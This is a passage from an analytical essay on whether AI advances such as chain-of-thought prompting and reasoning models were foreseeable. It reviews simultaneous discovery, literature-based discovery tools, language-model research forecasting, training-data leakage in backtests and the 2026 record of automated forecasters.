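### The argument from simultaneous discovery

People who consider an advance inevitable often point out that several groups made it at once. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently, including calculus, natural selection and the telephone. They argued that once a society has the necessary parts, somebody will put them together. In 1961 another sociologist, Robert Merton, described multiple discovery as the normal pattern. He suspected that many discoveries have a single discoverer only because rivals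 stopped work when they heard the news.

Applied to forecasting, the argument runs:

1. Several groups made the advance independently at about the same time.
2. They could do so only because the necessary knowledge and equipment already existed, so the advance was within reach.
3. An informed observer could have seen what was within reach, and so could have predicted the advance.

Whether several groups made the same advance depends on how loosely one describes it. The historian Thomas Kuhn examined a dozen people who share the credit for the conservation of energy and found that they had said quite different things. Gwern counts scratchpads and chain-of-thought prompting as rediscoveries of what GPT-3's users had found in 2020. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) treats them as distinct, because a scratchpad stores results for later steps to reuse, while a chain of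 thought simply continues from one step to the next. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023) describes another version that needs no examples, only the instruction to think step by step. All of these are one discovery made many times if it is described as "models do better if they write out their work," but a more exact description gives four techniques with one origin each.

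The discoverers were often not independent either. The scratchpad and chain-of-thought papers both came from Google and shared an author, and Wei and colleagues, who wrote the chain-of-thought paper, thank four other members of the scratchpad team for discussions. DeepSeek's R1 and a similar model from Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, appeared in the same week of January 2025. Neither team seems to have copied the other, but both had known for four months that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1. Learning that a method works saves a rival much of the work of finding out, even if the details are secret.

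The most convincing part of the argument is the inference that an advance was within reach if several people discovered it at about the same time. Players of a text adventure found step-by-step prompting within weeks of getting access to a large enough model, without funding or coordination. The discovery is unlikely to have depended on any one of them.

But an advance can be within reach and still quite likely to be missed. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, imagined a thousand blindfolded people who each reach for one of a thousand apples at random. On average, 368 apples are chosen by nobody, 368 by one person, and 264 by two or more. So 42% of the apples found are "multiple discoveries", even though each apple had only a 63% chance of being found. Lists like Ogburn and Thomas's leave out the advances that everyone missed.

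Groups can also fail simultaneously. Different programmers with the same idea released Auto-GPT and BabyAGI within about a week of each other. The timing showed only that the idea was obvious to try. Anyone who took it as evidence that the idea would work would have been wrong for two and a half years.

Even a discovery that is certain to come may have no predictable date. Newton developed calculus about ten years before Leibniz, and Darwin wrote out his theory of natural selection 14 years before Wallace sent him the same theory. If an advance has a 10% chance of arriving each year, it has a 65% chance of arriving within ten years but only a 19% chance of arriving within two. Ogburn and Thomas's argument therefore supports long-range forecasts much better than it supports forecasts one to two years ahead.

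After a developer has publicly demonstrated a result and at least hinted at the method, rivals with similar resources will probably match it soon. In September 2024, a competent observer could therefore have given a high probability to a rival reasoning model appearing within a year. Google and two Chinese companies had released early ones by the end of December.

### What someone could have foreseen a year ahead

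Suppose a competent reader had tried to forecast each advance twelve months before it came out, using only public information.

| Advance | Idea | Date | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought paper, January 2022 | Yes, GPT-3 users had described it | Roughly, since the experiment was cheap | No |
| Minerva, June 2022 | Only in part, and early tests had failed | No | No |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Yes | Roughly, as several companies had the parts | No |
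| o1, September 2024 | Yes, in print since 2021 | No | No |

Anyone who fills in such a table already knows how the advances turned out, so the "yes" entries are probably too generous. The "no" entries in the last column are more reliable, because early tests or failed products suggested a small effect or none for three of the advances. For the fourth, step-by-step prompting, users had reported striking examples, but nobody had published a score from which to estimate the gain.

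The size of the effect was hard to foresee partly because tests on small models were misleading. Writing out steps made small models perform worse and large ones much better, so a trend line fitted to the small models' results would have sloped the wrong way. A forecaster could have allowed for this by asking whether an idea that fails now would succeed if each step became more reliable, but the answer would also have been "yes" for agents in 2023.

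Reasoning models come closest to being an advance that people should have foreseen. A well-read forecaster listing the most promising ways to improve mathematical reasoning in September 2023 would surely have included reinforcement learning on checkable answers. She would also have listed step grading, tree search and much larger pre-training. No public evidence showed which would work best, so she might reasonably have given reinforcement learning a one-in-three chance of producing the next big gain. That would have been a good forecast, but one in three is far too low to call the advance foreseeable at the time.

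## Computer searches for discoveries, tested on past literature

A computer can go through far more of the published literature than even a well-read forecaster can. Since the 1980s, researchers have searched papers for discoveries that nobody has made yet. They usually backtest a search by checking later papers to see what happened to each candidate it listed.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

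The best-known success did not need much computing. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist and not a physician, proposed a treatment for Raynaud's disease, in which small blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up in the cold. *EpiphaNet*, an article about a later search tool, describes his reasoning roughly like this:

1. He searched the literature on Raynaud's disease and found a few reports that patients' blood was unusually thick and their red cells unusually stiff.
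2. He searched for articles on those properties of blood whose titles did not mention Raynaud's disease.
3. Some of these articles reported that fish oil in the diet made blood thinner and red cells more flexible.
4. He concluded that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, which nobody had suggested in print.

Swanson did this by hand, from the titles of articles, according to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*. He used 25 articles on fish oil and 34 on the blood changes, and nothing in their references connected the two groups. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* records that he called such facts "undiscovered public knowledge". Steinhardt made the same kind of discovery in 2022 when he observed that two published models were good at different subjects.

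Doctors in Albany then tested fish oil on 32 patients. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) describes a double-blind trial in which patients took 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil. In a letter about the early results, Swanson quoted the doctors' conclusion that fish oil may improve patients' tolerance of cold. The trial was small. The doctors also gave their own reason for expecting a benefit, so they might have run it without Swanson's work.

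Programs that repeat Swanson's search find fish oil, but far down the list. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ranked everything that shared intermediate concepts with Raynaud's disease, and fish oil came 1,025th. Magnesium, which Swanson had linked to migraine in the same way, came 166th on the migraine list. *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* used only records from before 1986 and ranked fish oil 128th. Fish oil rose to 45th after the researchers trained a filter to discard unhelpful intermediate concepts and allowed only certain kinds of concept, but they already knew that a good filter should favour fish oil.

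Researchers distinguish *open* discovery, which starts from the disease and has to find the remedy, from *closed* discovery, which starts from both and looks for a link between them. A forecaster needs open discovery, but *Extending the mutual information measure* states that Swanson did not use it in these cases. If that is right, he had a hunch about fish oil and used the literature to support it, which is much easier than picking fish oil from a thousand candidates.

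### Ranking materials by word associations

Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019) followed thousands of chains of intermediate concepts at once, rather than one as Swanson had, in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*. They collected 3.3 million abstracts and used them to train Word2vec, an algorithm that learns to predict which words appear near each other. Word2vec gives each word a list of 200 numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers.

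The researchers looked for thermoelectric materials, which turn heat into electricity. They ranked chemical compounds by how closely their numbers matched those for "thermoelectric", and left out every compound that had appeared in an abstract with that word or a related one. A compound could still rank high if it often appeared near terms such as "band gap" that also appear in papers about thermoelectrics.

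For the backtest, they retrained the algorithm once for each year from 2001 to 2018, using only abstracts published before that year, and took the top 50 compounds. These were eight times as likely as random compounds from the same abstracts to be studied as thermoelectrics within five years. They were only three times as likely as random compounds with a band gap, which is a fairer comparison because most thermoelectrics need a band gap and any materials scientist would have known to look for one.

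None of the five compounds ranked highest using abstracts from before 2009 was reported as a thermoelectric within the next two years. One, a compound of copper, gallium and tellurium, was reported in 2012 and is now among the best thermoelectrics. Two more took eight or nine years. By 2019, nobody had studied the other two, which contain toxic or expensive elements.

### Pairs of AI concepts

Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, applied a similar idea to AI research. They extracted 64,719 concepts from the titles and abstracts of 143,000 papers and connected two concepts whenever a paper mentioned both. The task was to take 10 million pairs that were unconnected one, three or five years before 2021 and rank them by how likely they were to be connected by 2021.

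They scored the rankings by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen pair that became connected ranks above a randomly chosen pair that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best of ten methods reached about 0.93, and over 0.99 for pairs that later appeared together in at least three papers.

Much simpler methods came close to these high scores. Adding up the connections that the two concepts already have beat some of the machine-learning methods, though never the best. Counting the neighbours that the two concepts share did nearly as well as the best. Popular concepts keep gaining new connections, and the ten most connected concepts in the network include "real world", "experimental result" and "large scale". A correct prediction can therefore be as trivial as a paper soon mentioning "large scale" together with an obscure algorithm.

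The method also finds only pairs of topics that papers have not yet connected. Papers had already combined reinforcement learning with language models by 2019, so a search run after that date could not have found the combination behind o1. Krenn presents the work as a step towards suggesting ideas to scientists, and in Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *Artificial intelligence predicts the future of artificial intelligence research* he compares the eventual tool to "an artificial muse".

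### Adding the researchers

To discover that a material has a certain property, someone has to know about both. *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (Sourati and Evans, 2023) therefore builds a network that includes authors as well as materials and properties. The program starts at a property, picks a random paper that mentions it, picks a random author or material from that paper, then picks another paper with that author or material, and so on. Materials that these random walks often reach are ones that researchers studying the property are likely to come across, by reading or through a colleague.

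They ranked materials by treating each walk as a sentence and running a Word2vec-style algorithm on the walks. With a cut-off of 2001, the top 50 materials for three electrical properties contained about twice as many later discoveries as Word2vec's top 50 from the abstracts. Some of the gain did not depend on including authors in the walks. A version that walked only through materials also clearly beat Word2vec, perhaps because it skipped the vague words that fill abstracts.

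For COVID-19 they set the cut-off at the start of 2020. Within a year, 36% to 38% of the suggested drugs had entered clinical trials, depending on the version of the program, compared with 10% of those suggested from text alone. The paper's summary claims an improvement of up to 400%, but an increase from 10% to 38% is 280%. The program also ranked authors by how likely they were to discover a new thermoelectric material. Averaged over 17 cut-off dates, 40% of its top 50 did so within a year. That is the best result here at a horizon of one to two years, though the program predicts only who will publish and not what they will find.

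### What gets studied, what works and what matters

Nearly all these scores measure what researchers went on to study. In the test by Tshitoyan and colleagues, a later paper that called a compound a poor thermoelectric would have counted as a success. A COVID drug that entered a trial and failed would also have counted as a success.

Testing whether the suggestions work requires other evidence. Tshitoyan and colleagues compared their ranking with physics calculations of the *power factor*, one of the properties that make a good thermoelectric. Their top ten candidates averaged 40.8, against 17.0 for known thermoelectrics and 11.5 for all candidates. They also compared the ranking with laboratory measurements of 83 materials and found a rank correlation of 0.59. However, some of the abstracts may already have reported how good those materials were.

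Sourati and Evans separated predicting what researchers would publish from finding good materials. They adjusted their program to favour materials that looked promising in the text but were only distantly connected to anyone who studied the property. As they strengthened this preference, researchers became much less likely to publish on the suggestions, while the suggestions' theoretical quality held up for longer and often exceeded that of real discoveries. If the theoretical scores are right, scientists miss good ideas because nobody working on related topics is likely to think of them. A forecast for the next two years should then favour ideas that many researchers are already close to, even though better ones are available.

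None of these tests measures whether a discovery will matter. Krenn and colleagues say that predicting a new connection doesn't show how important it is, and they suggest predicting citations next. Citations would be an improvement, but they partly measure attention. The first signs of an advance may also be missing from the literature. In 2020, players of a text adventure game were prompting GPT-3 to reason step by step, and a search limited to scientific abstracts would have missed this.

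### Good rankings, mostly false leads

Important advances are rare, so even an excellent ranking can consist mostly of failures. Suppose that researchers have 1,000 untried ideas, of which five will turn out to be real advances. A program ranks them with an AUC of 0.93, as good as Krenn's best. On average, then, 7% of the 995 failures, about 70 ideas, rank above any given advance. One ranking that fits has the advances in places 11, 32, 63, 104 and 153:

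| Ideas tried, from the top | Real advances | False leads | Advances expected from a random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 2 | 48 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 3 | 97 | 0.5 |
| 153 | 5 | 148 | 0.8 |

The top 50 ideas contain eight times as many advances as a random 50, the same factor that Tshitoyan and colleagues reported, but 96% of the 50 are still false leads. The list is valuable to a laboratory that can test 50 compounds cheaply. A forecaster who called all 50 coming breakthroughs, however, would be wrong 48 times, and people would later remember the other two as proof that the advances had been visible all along.

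Krenn's task was easier than this example in one respect, because 1% to 3% of the pairs became connected, whereas only 0.5% of the ideas in the example succeed. The true share for ideas that change a field is presumably even lower.

### Asking a language model which idea will work

Language models can read a description of an idea and try to judge whether it will work. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of ideas with the same goal from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its safety rules. The model had to predict which idea did better on most of the benchmarks in the paper.

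Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs of ideas and gave it a tool for finding related papers from before June 2024, when its training data ended. On 1,585 pairs with at least one idea from after that date, it was right 77% of the time. Without fine-tuning it scored 52%, which they describe as no better than guessing. That somewhat understates its performance, because they asked each question twice, with the ideas in both orders, and marked the answer wrong if it changed. Guessing at random each time would have scored 25%.

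The model's accuracy was about the same on pairs where the older idea won, so it was not simply picking the newer one. That shortcut could have worked often, since authors tend to publish when their new method wins. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not lead the model to choose them, but it slightly favored longer descriptions.

The comparison with people is less convincing. Twenty-five researchers judged 45 pairs in their own fields, with five people judging each pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the model was right on 29 (64.4%). With 45 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the model's accuracy runs from about 50% to 77%. The best person on each topic, chosen afterwards, together got 27 pairs right.

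Wen and colleagues also tested the model on 33 comparisons between an unpublished idea and an existing method. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each idea, and nothing about the results was on the internet. The model correctly predicted the better performer in 21 comparisons (63.6%). This is the cleanest of their tests, but the uncertainty interval, 47% to 78%, includes the 50% expected from guessing. A natural baseline would be to predict that the existing method always wins, because most new ideas fail.

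Even 77% accuracy would be of limited use to a forecaster. If the model ranked the 1,000 invented ideas above with that accuracy, about 229 failures would, on average, rank ahead of a real advance. The pairs also come from published papers, which leave out most failures. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains much smaller models on similar pairs from public benchmark tables, so the approach may at least come to require less computing power.

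### Models trained only on old text

GPT-4.1's training data cover most of the discoveries researchers would want to test it on. In *Vintage Large Language Models*, Evans proposes training models only on text from before a chosen date. Researchers could then take a model whose text ends in 2019, feed it the news month by month and ask it about the pandemic, or test whether a model whose text ends in 1989 can come up with inventions made later.

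*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes *talkie*, a model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. It was the largest such model that its makers knew of in April 2026. They propose testing it on a helicopter patent from 1935, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines and a photocopying patent from 1942, but they report no results on these. They also repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind: could a model trained up to 1911 discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915?

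They did measure how much probability the model gave to the wording of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. The probability was lower for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This is only a first step towards measuring foresight, since a description of a later event can get a low probability simply because it contains new words.

In another experiment, they showed models trained on the old text some examples of programs in Python, a language invented about sixty years after the cut-off, and asked them to write new ones. The correct answers were all one-line programs or small changes to an example. In one, the model reversed a simple cipher by changing a plus sign to a minus. That is impressive for a model with no knowledge of computers, but far less than inventing the computer would require.

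### Leakage

A backtest is reliable only if it excludes knowledge from after its cut-off date. *Leakage* occurs when later knowledge gets into the test, and it makes a method look better at forecasting than it is.

Later knowledge can enter through the training data. Levine and colleagues filtered their collection for anachronisms, yet an earlier version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his laws, and the current version contains some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Some old books carry modern introductions, some library records have wrong dates, and modern software for transcribing scanned pages sometimes inserts modern facts. Levine and colleagues also used present-day Claude models to train talkie in conversation, which they admit affects its behaviour.

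**Retrieval** can also leak later information into a test. Wen and colleagues restricted their tool to papers from before June 2024, so it could not retrieve later ones. But a search engine may rank old papers by how often people read or cited them afterwards, in which case the order of the results reflects later information even if every paper predates the cutoff.

The **choice of questions** is the hardest to control. The three inventions proposed for testing talkie are famous because they worked. A model that answered "yes, someone will build that" to every patent would get all three right, so a fair test must also include forgotten patents from the 1930s. Describing an invention in the question also gives away most of the solution, as it did for Mandel's mock jurors. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests old-text models on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, and acknowledges that a modern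 model helped select the events, which biases the test towards events covered in that model's training data.

A similar problem develops more slowly with old benchmarks. *Historical Anchors for Scientific Forecasting on Human-Aware Knowledge Graphs* (2026) reuses the candidate lists from Sourati and Evans and uses the later discoveries only for scoring. But researchers can see which kinds of method have done well on those lists, and will tend to build more of them.

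Telling a model to ignore everything after a given year works less well than training it only on text from before that year. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reproduces a standard prompt that tells a modern model to answer as if its memory ended in a given year, and to ignore later events "even if they seem obvious". The prompt does not change the model's parameters, so the model struggles to ignore what it has learned, just as Fischhoff's students could not ignore an outcome when he asked them to. After an advance, people write thousands of pages explaining why it worked, and a model trained on those pages has learned which of the earlier facts turned out to be important. Researchers can address this hindsight bias by training another model without those pages, but they cannot remove what a person has already learned.

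Leakage does not have to be large to mislead. Suppose a model can really predict 60% of yes-or-no questions, and its training data contain the answers to a fifth of them. Its score will be

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%

Researchers who suspect this can test it with new questions from after the training data ended. They would need about 150 questions for a gap of 8 points to reach two standard errors. With 50, the standard error is about 7 points, so they could easily miss the gap.

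Clean tests also become contaminated quickly as new models are trained on more recent data. Ai2, a research institute, asks models to forecast papers from the year after October 2024, and says that contamination is impossible because much of the data is newer than leading models' training. *Proof of Time* freezes the evidence at one date and takes the answers from a later one. Its cut-off for most models is January 2025, but GPT-5.2's training data run to the end of August 2025, so the cut-off for that model had to move to September. The answers on benchmark scores date from October, so the forecast horizon shrank from nine months to about one. GPT-5.2's training data would also cover most of Ai2's test year.

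*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) uses a rolling cut-off instead. In each of 624 episodes across 52 topics, a model reads a field's papers up to some date and proposes up to five ideas, which the researchers compare with later papers. Researchers can add episodes as new papers appear, but the method again tests how well a model predicts what people will study.

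### Automated forecasters in 2026

Questions about events that have not happened yet avoid most of these problems, because no training data or search engine can contain the answers. Automated forecasters now compete against people on such questions. Most are ordinary language models inside a program that makes them search for evidence, divide up the research and combine the results.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reviews the record of AI forecasters up to the summer of 2026. On Metaculus, unmodified models were close to the crowd's forecast by May but well behind the best professional forecasters. An earlier Metaculus study had found that a good surrounding program improved forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the models. Adding that improvement to the trend puts the best automated forecasters at about 31 points on Metaculus's scale in July, compared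 with 36 for the professionals. At the recent rate of 0.9 points a month, they would catch up in about six months. That estimate combines two extrapolations, and developers told the blog that the nine-month figure was already out of date.

Direct contests between people and programs are closer but noisier. In the spring Metaculus Cup, which had about 50 questions, people took the first two places and a program from the company Preseen came third. Partway through the summer cup, one of Preseen's programs was 40th. Only two of the people in the spring top ten were in the top ten again, along with two programs, so a single cup is weak evidence of who is better. Developers also report very large profits. One says his program turned $35 into $2 million on a betting market in seven months. Astral Codex Ten believes him, but people whose programs lost money were probably less likely to report it.

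The cups' questions are about things like elections in Nepal or an American attack on Iran, so the results are weak evidence about forecasts of AI. Even matching superforecasters may not be enough there, because a program built to forecast like them could be too cautious about AI, as they were in the Persuasion Tournament. The blog's author asked two programs how likely the United States and China were to agree on a treaty to slow AI, enforced by monitoring data centres. Their forecasts were 1% and 2.2%, which can't be scored yet. He supports such a treaty, and admits that he rejected the forecasts the first time they conflicted with his views.

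The low cost of these forecasts may turn out to be more useful than their accuracy. One forecast on whether colds will become half as common by 2040 took five minutes and cost $8. At that price, somebody could record a probability for each of 1,000 research ideas for $8,000. Doing so before anyone knows which ideas will work would keep the failures in the count. Forecasts of AI benchmarks could be checked sooner. *Proof of Time* already asks models to predict the following year's best scores, and has left those answers unscored until the results come in.
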